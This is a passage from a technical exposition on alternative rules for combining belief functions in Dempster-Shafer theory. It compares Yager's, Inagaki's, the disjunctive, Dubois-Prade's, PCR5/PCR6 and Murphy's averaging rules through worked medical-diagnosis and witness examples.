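m(A) = m∩(A) for every non-empty A other than Θ

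m(Θ) = m∩(Θ) + κ, and m(∅) = 0

For the two doctors, tumour keeps its 0.0001 and Θ gets 0.9999. When κ is zero, the rule gives the same result as Dempster's.

Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova (2008), in *A Comparative Analysis of Alternative Rules of Belief Combination*, justify this by arguing that contradictory assessments cannot reduce the uncertainty that existed before them, so the conflicting part of the evidence should leave us as ignorant as we were. *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* compares κ to a discount. Unlike ordinary discounting, this requires no estimate of reliability, because the amount of conflict determines how much mass moves to Θ.

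For the two murder witnesses, who contradicted each other about the killer's sex, Yager's rule gives 0.28 to male, 0.18 to female and 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54 to Θ, where Dempster's rule gave 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. The 0.42 comes from the case in which both witnesses are reliable. Conditioning removes that case as impossible, while Yager's rule keeps it and treats it as one in which we learned nothing. Anyone who fully trusts the model of two independent witnesses has no reason to use Yager's rule. The rule makes more sense if the contradiction casts doubt on the model itself, for example on the witnesses' reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6.

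Because Yager's rule involves no division, small changes in the masses cause only small changes in the result. Dempster's rule switched from a certain tumour to a certain concussion when the first doctor moved 0.01 from tumour to concussion. After the same change, Yager's rule gives 0.0099 to concussion and 0.9901 to Θ, which is practically the same as its earlier answer. If the first doctor is certain of meningitis, Θ gets 1. A mathematical reviewer of *On the Dempster-Shafer framework and new combination rules* agreed that Yager's rule behaves better than Dempster's in the paper's examples, but objected that the paper neglects statistical independence. The objection is fair, because Yager's rule, like Dempster's, multiplies masses and so counts a scan twice when two physicians have read it.

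Yager's rule also helps the doctors' patient less than it seems to. Tumour has a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of 1, while meningitis and concussion each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.9999. Dividing the mass on Θ equally among the three diseases gives tumour 0.3334 and the others 0.3333 each, so anyone who has to pick one disease will still pick tumour, though only narrowly. Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova observe that Yager's rule keeps the ratios between masses that Dempster's rule would produce. This holds for every set except Θ, so the rule removes the false certainty without changing which of the smaller sets has the most mass.

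### Mass on Θ is still a claim

In Yager's result for the doctors, the 0.9999 on Θ is strictly support for the claim that the patient has meningitis, concussion or a tumour, although people often read it as "we don't know". That claim is false if the patient has a brain abscess.

Whether this matters depends on the question. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, gives the example of a temperature in kelvin, which must be zero or above, so the frame is complete by construction. In risk analysis, by contrast, people list the scenarios they can think of, and Denœux remarks that many industrial disasters happen because nobody foresaw a scenario. A list of diagnoses is much more like a list of scenarios than a temperature scale.

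In the earlier example, the late scan gives 0.999 to abscess, newly added to the frame, and 0.001 to tumour. The doctors' mass of 0.9999 is still on {meningitis, concussion, tumour}, which is no longer the whole frame. The scan's support for abscess conflicts with that set and with {tumour}, so Yager's rule moves 0.999 to the enlarged frame. This improves on Dempster's rule, which made tumour certain, but abscess still has a belief of 0, with a plausibility of 0.999.

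An analyst could instead argue that the 0.9999 meant only ignorance, and move it to the enlarged frame before combining. Abscess then gets a belief of about 0.999. Both calculations use the same recorded masses, but they differ in whether the analyst takes Θ to be a set of three diseases or a placeholder for not knowing. A mass function cannot represent this difference.

### Why the order matters

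Yager's rule is not associative. Take the two doctors and, on the original frame, a scan that gives 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to Θ:

| Order of combination | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two doctors, then the scan | 0.89991 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.10008 |
| First doctor and scan, then second doctor | 0 | 0.00891 | 0.00010 | 0.99099 |
| Second doctor and scan, then first doctor | 0.89100 | 0 | 0.00901 | 0.09999 |
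| All three together | 0 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

The same evidence gives meningitis a mass of about 0.9 or 0, depending on the order of combination. In the first row, the conflict between the two doctors moves 0.9999 to Θ. Because {meningitis} ∩ Θ = {meningitis}, adding the scan then keeps nearly all of its 0.9 on meningitis. In the second row, combining the first doctor's evidence with the scan puts 0.99 on meningitis. The second doctor's evidence conflicts with all of that 0.99, so it moves to Θ.

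The result can depend on the order of the sources if the analyst moves the conflict to Θ after each combination. Once it is on Θ, it looks the same as ordinary ignorance, and the next combination can turn it into support for a smaller set. Yager therefore combines all the sources conjunctively first and leaves the conflict on the empty set, where it stays because the intersection of ∅ with any set is ∅. After the last source, the analyst moves the total conflict κ to Θ once, so the result no longer depends on the order.

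Yager (1987), in *Quasi-Associative Operations in the Combination of Evidence*, calls operations of this kind quasi-associative and includes averaging among them. Averaging an old average with a new number gives the wrong answer, but if you keep the running total and the count, you can add numbers in any order and divide at the end. In Yager's rule, the conjunctive masses, including κ, serve as the running total. Analysts can therefore add sources as they arrive, provided they store these masses as well as the published result.

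The last row of the table shows a drawback of moving κ only once. The first doctor and the scan both favour meningitis, but it gets no mass because the second doctor ruled it out. Under this version of the rule, a single source that gives an answer zero plausibility keeps belief in that answer at zero, however many other sources support it. The answer does remain plausible, unlike under Dempster's rule.

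Undecided sources cause a different problem. If ten sources each split their mass equally between meningitis and concussion, κ is 0.998, and Yager's rule moves all the conflicting mass to Θ. This gives tumour a plausibility of 0.998, even though all ten sources ruled it out.

### Inagaki's family between Yager and Dempster

In 1991 Toshiyuki Inagaki put Yager's and Dempster's rules into a single family with one parameter, k:

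m(A) = (1 + kκ) · m∩(A) for every non-empty A other than Θ

The remaining mass goes to the frame Θ. When k = 0, the factor is 1 and the rule is Yager's. When k = 1/(1 − κ), the factor is also 1/(1 − κ) and the rule is Dempster's. So k controls how much of the conflict becomes extra support for the narrower sets and how much becomes ignorance.

Values above Dempster's are possible too. At the upper limit, k = 1/(1 − κ − m∩(Θ)), the frame keeps only its conjunctive mass and the narrower sets share all of κ. The jaundice case, with κ = 0.56, shows the range:

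| k | Hepatitis | Cirrhosis | Θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Yager) | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.584 |
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.131 | 0.351 |
| 2.27 (Dempster) | 0.545 | 0.191 | 0.055 |
| 2.40 (upper limit) | 0.563 | 0.197 | 0.024 |

Hepatitis has about 2.9 times the mass of cirrhosis in every row. Inagaki required this ratio to stay constant, arguing that changing it would take knowledge of which source is more credible. Because of this requirement, no rule in the family gives a good result for the two doctors. Meningitis and concussion have no conjunctive mass, so multiplying by 1 + kκ leaves them at zero, and k only affects how the mass is divided between tumour and Θ.

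An analyst also cannot fix k once and use it for every patient, because the same value has very different effects in different cases. In the doctors' example, k can range from 0 to 10,000, and k = 1 raises the mass on tumour only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. In the jaundice case, k = 1 moves the result 44% of the way from Yager's rule to Dempster's. Inagaki, who applied the family to safety systems that respond to fault warnings, left the choice of k as an open problem, though experiments, simulations or an expert's expectations could guide it in a particular application. Dempster's rule is the only associative member of the family.

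### Taking unions: the disjunctive rule

Yager's rule assigns all the conflicting mass to the whole frame of discernment, whatever the sources disagreed about. In the doctors' case this seems to discard useful information. Nearly all of the conflict comes from one doctor favouring meningitis and the other concussion, and a listener would normally conclude that the patient probably has one of the two.

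Denœux explains the alternative with plain sets. If one source places the answer in B, another places it in C, and B and C have no member in common, the sources cannot both be right. It is then safer to conclude that the answer is in the union B ∪ C, which is true if at least one source is right.

Dubois and Prade, in *A Set-Theoretic View of Belief Functions*, turned the union into a rule of its own in 1986. The disjunctive rule multiplies masses as before, but gives every product to the union of the two sets, whether or not they overlap:

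m∪(A) = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all pairs with B ∪ C = A

The rule produces no conflict, because the union of two non-empty sets cannot be empty. It is also associative. Dubois and Prade showed that the combined belief in any set A is the product of the two separate beliefs, Bel₁(A) · Bel₂(A), since the union of two sets lies inside A exactly when both sets do. Each doctor's belief in {meningitis, concussion} is 0.99, so the combined belief is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

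The disjunctive rule's drawback is that it loses more precision with every source. Suppose two witnesses both testify that the killer is male, with masses of 0.7 and 0.6. The rule gives male 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, less than either witness gave alone, even though they agree. Conjunctive combination of the first two jaundice observations gave a belief of 0.42 in cirrhosis, but every union of their focal sets is the whole frame, so the disjunctive rule returns total ignorance. It also returns total ignorance whenever one source puts all its mass on Θ, so if one of several experts knows nothing, the rule discards what the others know.

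### Dubois and Prade's compromise

Dubois and Prade's second rule, from 1988, uses intersections where it can and unions where it must:

m(A) = m∩(A) + Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅ and B ∪ C = A

Here A is any non-empty set, and m(∅) = 0. For the doctors, each of the four products now goes to a set that reflects what the two of them said:

| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | Goes to |
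| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meningitis | Concussion | 0.9801 | {meningitis, concussion} |
| Meningitis | Tumour | 0.0099 | {meningitis, tumour} |
| Tumour | Concussion | 0.0099 | {concussion, tumour} |
| Tumour | Tumour | 0.0001 | {tumour} |

Meningitis and concussion each get a plausibility of 0.99 and tumour gets about 0.02. Haenni's treatment of the example, which discounted the doctors and kept Dempster's rule, led to much the same plausibilities. Sharing each set's mass equally among its members gives 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. These are also the most intuitive figures so far, and nobody had to supply a reliability to get them. (Anyone who ranks single diseases by belief will still choose tumour, with 0.0001 against 0.)

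The disjunctive rule gives the same masses for the doctors, because the only pair of sets that overlaps is {tumour} with {tumour}, whose union and intersection are the same. We therefore can't use this example to judge which of the two rules is better, but we can use the jaundice observations, because every set in one overlaps every set in the other. Dubois and Prade's second rule combines these observations as Dempster's does and keeps the belief of 0.42 in cirrhosis.

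*Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* states the assumption behind Dubois and Prade's rule as the principle that both sources are right when their sets overlap, and one of them is right when the sets do not. But overlapping sets do not show that both sources are reliable. If a mistaken physician suspects "cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer" and a colleague suspects "hepatitis or cirrhosis", their sets overlap on cirrhosis, and the rule supports cirrhosis as firmly as if both physicians were right.

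The switch from intersection to union is also abrupt, because two sets count as fully compatible if they share even one answer and as fully opposed if they share none. *Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity* (Martin and Osswald, 2008) proposes a gradual version that splits each product between the intersection and the union. In one of its formulas, the intersection's share is the number of answers the two sets share, divided by the size of the smaller set. {Hepatitis, cirrhosis} and {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} share one answer and the smaller set has two, so half of the 0.42 goes to cirrhosis and half to the whole frame. This seems a reasonable way to allow for doubtful agreement, but the result then depends on how finely the frame is divided. For example, splitting cirrhosis into two subtypes would raise the intersection's share from one half to two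 thirds.

### A third doctor who knows nothing

Dubois and Prade's rule is not associative either. The two doctors and the scan for meningitis give these results, where M and C stand for meningitis and concussion:

| Order of combination | {M} | {M, C} | Θ | Other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two doctors, then the scan | 0.8910 | 0.0980 | 0.0089 | 0.0021 |
| First doctor and scan, then second doctor | 0 | 0.9801 | 0.0089 | 0.0110 |
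| Second doctor and scan, then first doctor | 0.8910 | 0.0980 | 0.0089 | 0.0021 |
| All three together | 0 | 0.8821 | 0.1089 | 0.0090 |

Combining the two doctors' reports first puts 0.9801 on {meningitis, concussion}, and the scan then narrows that pair to meningitis. If the second doctor's report is instead added last, to the combined scan and first report, its support for concussion widens the answer to both diseases. The order matters a little less than with Yager's rule, because even the worst case leaves most of the mass on two diseases, but the belief in meningitis is still 0.89 in the first order and 0 in the second.

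Denœux advises combining all the sources at once with the natural extension of the formula, which assigns each product to the intersection of all the sets if they have a common member and to their union otherwise. This removes the dependence on order, but it lets a source with no information change the result. If a third doctor knows nothing and puts all the mass on Θ, the product for meningitis, concussion and Θ goes to the union of the three, which is Θ, because meningitis and concussion have no common member. The same happens to every other conflicting product. The result is 0.0001 on tumour and 0.9999 on Θ, the same as under Yager's rule.

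So a doctor with no opinion can erase the conclusion that the patient has meningitis or concussion. Such doctors are easy to leave out, but a doctor who puts 0.99 on Θ and 0.01 on meningitis has almost the same effect. *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* makes it a basic requirement that a totally ignorant source should not change the result, and this extension does not meet it.

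The same paper says that storing the conjunctive result makes Dubois and Prade's rule quasi-associative, as it does Yager's. The analyst has to keep a separate entry for each clash, such as "meningitis with concussion: 0.9801", because a single stored κ does not show which sets clashed. Θ contains every answer, so it adds nothing to an entry, and the analyst can take the unions after the last source. This solves the problem of the ignorant doctor, but the number of entries can grow quickly as sources arrive.

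### What each rule keeps and what it costs

With two sources, Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule agree on the mass of each single answer. Both leave it at its conjunctive value, because the union of two disjoint non-empty sets has at least two members, so neither rule moves conflicting mass to a single answer. They differ only in how they distribute that mass over larger sets. On a frame with two answers the rules are identical, so they give the same result in the murder witness example.

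Denœux describes nonspecificity, a measure of how much precision a result has lost. It is the average of log₂|A| over the focal sets, weighted by mass, where |A| is the number of answers in A. A single answer scores 0, a pair scores 1 and a set of three scores about 1.58. In the doctors' example, Dempster's rule scores 0, Dubois and Prade's scores 1.00 and Yager's scores 1.58.

An example from Denœux with the frame {a, b, c} can be used to compare all four rules. The first source gives 0.5 to {b}, 0.2 to {a, b} and 0.3 to {a, c}, and the second gives 0.1 to {a}, 0.4 to {a, b} and 0.5 to {c}. The conflict mass is 0.40.

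| Rule | {a} | {b} | {c} | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} | Θ | Nonspecificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Yager | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.13 |

Dubois and Prade's rule is never less precise than Yager's when there are two sources, because each union lies inside Θ. It also excludes any hypothesis that both sources exclude. If two sources each put 0.5 on meningitis and 0.5 on concussion, Dubois and Prade's rule puts 0.5 on {meningitis, concussion} and gives tumour a plausibility of 0, whereas Yager's rule gives it 0.5.

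The extra precision of Dubois and Prade's rule depends on a stronger assumption, that at least one source is reliable. Yager's rule needs only a weaker assumption, although Lefevre and colleagues attribute the stronger one to both rules. Suppose the patient has a tumour, so both doctors' preferred diagnoses are wrong. Dubois and Prade's rule has then put 0.9801 on a false claim, that the patient has meningitis or concussion. Yager's rule has put 0.9999 on a true claim, but one too broad to guide treatment.

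Neither rule favours the better-supported side of a disagreement. In Tchamova and Dezert's example, the first doctor rules out disease C, and the second puts 0.8 on it. Yager's rule moves that 0.8 to Θ, so the second opinion now has an effect, raising C's plausibility to 0.8. But if ten more doctors support C and the analyst combines all the opinions at once, belief in C stays at 0 under Yager's rule and only its plausibility rises. Splitting each conflict between the answers that produced it can instead give a contested answer mass of its own.

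### A disease that nobody listed

Both rules assign all mass to non-empty subsets of Θ, so an abscess that is missing from the frame has a belief and plausibility of 0, as it does under Dempster's rule.

The two rules give different results if the analyst included abscess in the frame but the doctors overlooked it. Θ then has four members, and Yager's rule gives abscess a plausibility of 0.9999, the same as meningitis. Dubois and Prade's rule still gives it 0, because no union of the doctors' diagnoses contains it. Yager's rule can therefore compensate for an oversight by the doctors, provided the analyst did not make the same one. However, it treats all overlooked diseases alike, so on a frame of 600 diseases, every disease that neither doctor mentioned would become as plausible as meningitis.

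In their 1986 paper, Dubois and Prade allow a source to put mass on the empty set when it is unclear whether the frame is exhaustive, or whether the question has an answer at all, as when someone asks the age of a person's car and the person has no car. The union of ∅ with any set C is C, so the disjunctive rule leaves mass on the empty set only when both sources put mass there. If one doctor assigns mass to ∅ because they suspect an unlisted disease, and the other assigns mass to concussion, the product of their masses goes to concussion. If each doctor assigns 0.3 to ∅, the combined result keeps 0.09 there.

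## Proportional conflict redistribution: returning conflict to its sources

Dubois and Prade's rule assigns each conflicting product to the union of the two sets that produced it. Proportional conflict redistribution, or PCR, instead divides the product between the two sets. Jean Dezert and Florentin Smarandache described five versions in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* and recommended the fifth, PCR5.

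Suppose one source gives mass x to a set A and the other gives mass y to a set B, where A and B have no member in common. The conflicting product is xy. PCR5 returns x/(x + y) of it to A and y/(x + y) to B. For two sources and any non-empty A, the whole rule is:

m(A) = m∩(A) + Σ [ m₁(A)² · m₂(B) / (m₁(A) + m₂(B)) + m₂(A)² · m₁(B) / (m₂(A) + m₁(B)) ], over all B with A ∩ B = ∅

The rule assigns 0 to the empty set and omits any fraction with a zero denominator. The squares arise because a source's mass on A appears twice, once in the conflicting product and once in the share of that product returned to A.

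For the two doctors, the calculation has four steps:

| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | To meningitis | To concussion | To tumour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meningitis, 0.99 | Concussion, 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.490050 | 0.490050 | |
| Meningitis, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.009801 | | 0.000099 |
| Tumour, 0.01 | Concussion, 0.99 | 0.0099 | | 0.009801 | 0.000099 |
| Tumour, 0.01 | Tumour, 0.01 | 0.0001 | | | 0.000100 |
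| **Total** | | **1** | **0.499851** | **0.499851** | **0.000298** |

This is close to what most people expect, and it doesn't require estimating the doctors' reliability. But tumour ends up with oddly little, about 0.0003, even though both doctors gave it 0.01 and it is the only diagnosis that neither ruled out.

The result also contains no ignorance. Every diagnosis has a plausibility equal to its belief, as in an ordinary probability distribution, whereas Dubois and Prade's rule left nearly all the mass on pairs. PCR5 can be more precise than Dempster's rule. In Denœux's example with the frame {a, b, c}, its nonspecificity is 0.11, compared with 0.13 for Dempster's rule, because PCR5 returns conflict only to the sets that clashed, most of which were single answers.

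With PCR5, small changes in the input no longer cause large swings in the result. If the first doctor moves 0.01 from tumour to concussion, concussion rises only from 0.49985 to 0.5. If the first doctor is certain of meningitis, Dempster's rule is undefined, while PCR5 gives 0.507 to meningitis and 0.493 to concussion. In the Tchamova–Dezert example, where a second doctor who put 0.8 on disease C had no effect on the result of Dempster's rule, PCR5 gives C about 0.49 (with a = 0.6 and b₁ = b₂ = 0.1).

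The same paper applies the rule to target tracking. A system has become certain that a vehicle is a truck, and a new sensor report gives 0.9 to car and 0.1 to truck. Under Dempster's rule, the system stays certain however many such reports follow. PCR5 lowers the mass on truck to 0.574, and one more report with 0.6 on car puts car ahead, at 0.520 to 0.480. This helps if the original certainty was a mistake. But the mass on truck falls to 0.574 whether the certainty came from one earlier report or a thousand, so a single bad reading can undo nearly all of a long, consistent record.

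### Three or more sources

With three sources, two of the masses in a conflicting product may be assigned to the same set, which makes "in proportion" ambiguous. Suppose one doctor gives 0.5 to meningitis and two others each give 0.5 to concussion. PCR5 multiplies the masses of the sources that agree, so it divides the product of all three masses, 0.125, between meningitis and concussion in the ratio 0.5 to 0.25. Meningitis gets 0.083 and concussion gets 0.042, although two of the three doctors support concussion.

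Martin and Osswald (2006), in *A new generalization of the proportional conflict redistribution rule stable in terms of decision*, found this counterintuitive and proposed PCR6, which adds the masses instead. The ratio becomes 0.5 to 1, and the shares swap. Martin, Osswald and colleagues (2009) note in *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* that the two rules give the same result whenever the masses in each conflicting product all belong to different sets. The rules are therefore always equivalent for two sources.

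Under PCR5, an answer can lose because it gains a supporter. Suppose four experts each give 0.58 to answer A and 0.42 to some other answer, a different one for each expert, while a fifth gives 0.57 to B and 0.43 to C. PCR5 chooses B, with 0.238 against 0.192 for A, while PCR6 chooses A, with 0.514 against 0.124. PCR5 also chooses A if any one of the five experts is left out. A's fourth supporter makes it lose because PCR5 multiplies the supporters' masses, so each extra factor of 0.58 makes A's weight smaller.

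The same thing happens with the two doctors and the scan from earlier, which gives 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to Θ:

| Order of combination | Meningitis | Concussion | Θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two doctors, then the scan | 0.789 | 0.211 | 0 |
| First doctor and scan, then second doctor | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0 |
| Second doctor and scan, then first doctor | 0.791 | 0.209 | 0 |
| All three together, PCR5 | 0.481 | 0.519 | 0 |
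| All three together, PCR6 | 0.640 | 0.355 | 0.005 |

Tumour gets at most about 0.0002 in every row. PCR5 applied to all three sources at once ranks concussion highest, though only one of them supports it. The order of combination still matters, but less than with Yager's rule or Dubois and Prade's, where changing the order reduced meningitis from about 0.9 to 0.

A drawback of PCR6 is that a source with no information changes the result. If a third doctor puts all the mass on Θ, PCR6 gives Θ a share of every conflicting product in proportion to that mass of 1. Meningitis and concussion fall to about 0.33 each, and Θ gets 0.34. An example from Martin and colleagues confirms that their formula for PCR6 gives Θ a share. Dezert and Smarandache avoid this in PCR5 by removing Θ from a product before dividing it, since Θ does not conflict with anything.

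*Definition of evidence fusion rules based on referee functions* (Dambreville, 2009) describes PCR6 as a procedure with a referee. Each source draws one of its focal sets at random, with probabilities equal to its masses. If the drawn sets have a common member, the referee returns their intersection. Otherwise the referee picks one of the drawn sets, with probability proportional to the mass its source gave it. Over many repetitions, the frequency of each returned set approaches its PCR6 mass. For the two doctors, about 98% of the draws pair meningitis with concussion, and the referee then picks either diagnosis with equal probability.

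The referee treats anything short of full agreement as no agreement, so two doctors who agree against a third gain only from having two entries in the draw. Dambreville therefore proposes a variant in which the referee first looks for the largest group of sources whose sets overlap. In the example with masses of 0.5, all of the 0.125 would then go to concussion. This rewards agreement much more strongly, which is reasonable if the two doctors examined the patient separately but risky if they read the same scan.

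### How often the choice of rule matters

Martin and Osswald tested how often these differences change a decision. They simulated two or three experts who each assigned masses to between two and seven classes. They drew the masses uniformly at random, discarded any draw that summed to more than 1, and assigned the remaining mass to Θ. They counted how often two rules ranked different classes first.

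| Comparison | 2 classes | 3 classes | 5 classes | 7 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two experts: PCR and conjunctive | 0.61% | 5.51% | 12.11% | 16.7% |
| Two experts: PCR and Dubois–Prade | 0.61% | 2.25% | 4.35% | 5.7% |
| Three experts: PCR6 and conjunctive | 1.04% | 8.34% | 18.38% | 25.1% |
| Three experts: PCR6 and Dubois–Prade | 1.04% | 5.11% | 9.23% | 11.3% |

Normalisation multiplies every class by the same factor, which leaves the decision unchanged, so the comparison with the conjunctive rule also applies to Dempster's. With two classes the choice of rule hardly mattered, but with seven classes and three experts it changed one decision in four. The decisions differed more often where conflict was high.

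The simulated cases have no correct answer, so the experiment measures how often the rules differ, not which is right more often. The paper's abstract goes further, stating that the chapter shows a fine-grained PCR rule "must be preferred". The evidence for that comes from the worked examples, which favour PCR6 over PCR5 fairly convincingly, and not from the simulation, which did not compare those two rules.

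### Objections and replies

PCR5 and PCR6 are not associative. *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* argues that associativity is convenient but not essential, and that the best result requires processing all the sources together anyway. It adds that PCR5, like Yager's rule, is quasi-associative. But for PCR5 the analyst has to store the separate masses behind every conflicting product as well as the conjunctive masses, because a conflict of 0.9801 cannot be divided without knowing which masses produced it.

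The number of those products grows quickly, so ten doctors with three focal sets each generate 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Dempster's rule can merge results after each doctor, so it never has to track more masses than the frame has subsets. Dezert and Smarandache concede that PCR5 gets harder to apply as sources and hypotheses multiply. They offer an approximation that combines all but the last source conjunctively and redistributes conflict only at the end, but the result depends on which source comes last. The referee procedure works better for PCR6, because its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of any mass is at most 0.005, however many combinations there are.

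A more serious objection is that nobody has derived the proportional split from a model of the sources. The two murder witnesses who contradicted each other had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. PCR5 divides the conflicting 0.42 in that ratio, which brings the totals to 0.51 for male, 0.37 for female and 0.12 for Θ. In the model, however, 0.42 is the probability that both witnesses are reliable, which their contradiction rules out.

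If the split is meant to estimate which witness to believe, given that exactly one is reliable, the first witness should get 61% of the conflict, not the 54% that PCR5 gives. The odds in the first witness's favour are 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.28 to 0.18. PCR5 also leaves less mass on Θ than conditioning did, 0.12 against 0.21. It is hard to see why a contradiction between two fallible witnesses should leave us with less ignorance than their reliabilities imply.

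Dezert and Smarandache reply that every combination rule is ad hoc to some degree and that theirs is no worse than the others. They also argue that a rule is better the more closely it retraces the steps of conjunctive combination, and they call this comparison mathematical, not subjective. Retracing the steps does show which sets conflicted, and it is a good reason to redistribute the conflict only among them, whereas Dempster's rule can also give it to uninvolved sets. But it does not show how much each conflicting set should receive. Despite its faults, Dempster's rule can be derived from conditional probability when its assumptions hold.

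Dambreville returned to this problem in *An Interpretation of Belief Functions by means of a Probabilistic Multi-modal Logic*, which notes that there is still no theoretical criterion for choosing a redistribution rule. The paper instead proposes a rule that uses a joint distribution over pairs of focal sets. This distribution must match both sources' masses, give nothing to contradictory pairs, and otherwise have as much entropy as possible, so that it adds no further assumptions about how the sources are related. For the two doctors no such distribution exists, because every pair except (tumour, tumour) is contradictory. The rule therefore leaves their evidence uncombined, as Zadeh and Ralescu would.

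### When the answers can overlap

PCR5 is part of Dezert–Smarandache theory (DSmT), which also changes what a source can support. In the standard theory, a source can support only unions of answers. Dezert and Smarandache (2009), in *An introduction to DSmT*, allow intersections as well, so a source can support "meningitis and concussion" as well as "meningitis or concussion". They call the set of everything that can be built from the answers with unions and intersections the hyper-power set. For three answers it has 19 members, compared with 8 in the ordinary power set, and for five answers it has 7,580, compared with 32.

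If all the diagnoses can occur together, the two doctors do not conflict. Conjunctive combination puts 0.9801 on "meningitis and concussion", 0.0099 on each of the other two pairs and 0.0001 on tumour. No mass falls on the empty set, so PCR5 redistributes nothing, and the combination is associative.

An analyst can also allow some overlaps and forbid others. Suppose meningitis and concussion can occur together but a tumour excludes both. The 0.9801 then stays on "meningitis and concussion", and PCR5 divides only the remaining conflict of 0.0198. Meningitis alone and concussion alone each end up with 0.0098, and tumour ends up with 0.0003, as before.

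Dezert and Smarandache designed the framework mainly for vague concepts with no sharp boundary, such as tall and small or hot and cold. They add that reliable sources can still conflict because they may understand the same words differently, so that one calls good what another calls bad. Cholvy objected that the ordinary theory can express everything the framework can, because one can always split overlapping answers into exclusive parts, such as "meningitis only", "concussion only" and "both". Three overlapping answers yield seven such parts, and so 128 subsets.

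Dezert and Smarandache accept this where such a split is possible. But they reply that the parts often have no clear meaning, as with colours, and that their framework saves the user from having to construct them. On the size of the hyper-power set, they answer that sources usually give mass to only a few of its members, so a program need not store the rest. For diseases, Cholvy's argument seems right, since "meningitis without concussion" is a clear diagnosis.

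### Overlapping answers and missing answers

DSmT drops exclusivity but keeps exhaustiveness. Dezert and Smarandache describe exhaustiveness as the one constraint that always remains, and say that an analyst who doubts that the frame is complete can close it by adding an element. Martin and colleagues also assume a closed world throughout.

Relaxing exclusivity does not help when the list of diseases is incomplete, because no intersection or union of listed diseases can describe an unlisted one. Suppose one patient has both meningitis and concussion, and another has a brain abscess, which is not on the list. Allowing overlaps assigns a mass of 0.9801 to meningitis and concussion together for both patients, which is right for the first but wrong for the second, who has neither disease. Adding abscess to a list of exclusive answers makes the second patient's diagnosis possible, but the first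 patient's remains impossible, and the doctors' conflict is still 0.9999.

PCR5 therefore fails the fourth-disease test. It gives an unlisted abscess a belief and plausibility of 0. On an exclusive frame, it gives the same values even if the analyst lists abscess but neither doctor mentions it, because it returns conflict only to sets that the doctors supported. Yager's rule gave a listed but unmentioned abscess a plausibility of 0.9999.

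The rule does much better once direct evidence for the missing disease arrives. Suppose the analyst adds abscess to the frame after combining the two doctors' opinions, and the late scan gives abscess 0.999 and tumour 0.001. Dempster's rule still made tumour certain, and Yager's left abscess with a belief of 0. PCR5 gives abscess 0.67 and leaves meningitis and concussion with 0.17 each. This improvement depends partly on the order of combination. If the analyst combines all three sources at once, with either PCR5 or PCR6, abscess gets only 0.34 because the scan is then just one of three sources.

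## Averaging the sources before combining them

Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule and PCR5 all accept the sources' masses as given and change where the conflict goes. In 2000 C. K. Murphy proposed keeping Dempster's rule and changing its inputs. With n sources, the analyst first averages their mass functions:

m̄(A) = [m₁(A) + … + mₙ(A)] / n, for every set A

The analyst then combines m̄ with itself n − 1 times by Dempster's rule, as if n separate sources had all reported the average.

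For the two doctors, the average is 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for tumour. With two sources, Murphy's rule combines this average with itself once. This gives 0.495² = 0.2450 for each of the first two diagnoses and 0.01² = 0.0001 for tumour, and dividing by their total of 0.4902 gives 0.4999, 0.4999 and 0.0002. PCR5 gives nearly the same answer. An answer stays in the average as long as one source supports it, so no single doctor can rule it out. If the first doctor becomes certain of meningitis, which leaves Dempster's rule undefined, Murphy's rule gives 0.505 to meningitis and 0.495 to concussion.

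### Why not stop at the average?

Plain averaging, which omits the second step, also gives a sensible answer for the doctors, but it never becomes more certain as agreeing evidence accumulates. If two witnesses testify that the killer is male, with masses of 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.65, less than the first witness's mass alone. Ten witnesses at 0.6 still average 0.6. Murphy's rule gives 1 − 0.35² = 0.88 for the two witnesses, the same as Dempster's rule to two decimals, and 0.9999 for the ten.

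*An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules* calls averaging "too mechanical, not well justified". One situation would justify the plain average, in which exactly one source deserves belief and each is equally likely to be that source. But this gives no reason to combine the average with itself.

Multiplying out the second step for two sources shows that a quarter of the mass comes from combining the first doctor's opinion with itself, a quarter from combining the second doctor's with itself, and only half from combining the two with each other. Nearly all of that half is conflict, which normalisation deletes. More than 99.9% of the surviving mass therefore comes from counting one doctor's opinion twice. This violates the requirement in Dempster's rule that the evidence be distinct, so Murphy's rule avoids the tumour diagnosis by breaking an assumption of the rule it relies on.

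A source with no information also changes the result. Suppose one witness supports "male" to degree 0.7 and another saw nothing. The average puts 0.35 on male and 0.65 on Θ, and combining it with itself gives male 0.58, whereas Dempster's rule applied directly to the two witnesses gives 0.7.

Because averaging is only quasi-associative, the analyst has to average all the sources at once or store their running total and count.

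### Giving outliers less weight

Murphy's rule gives every source the same weight. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2004) proposed a weighted average instead, in which a source far from the others counts for less. Later papers usually call this Deng's method.

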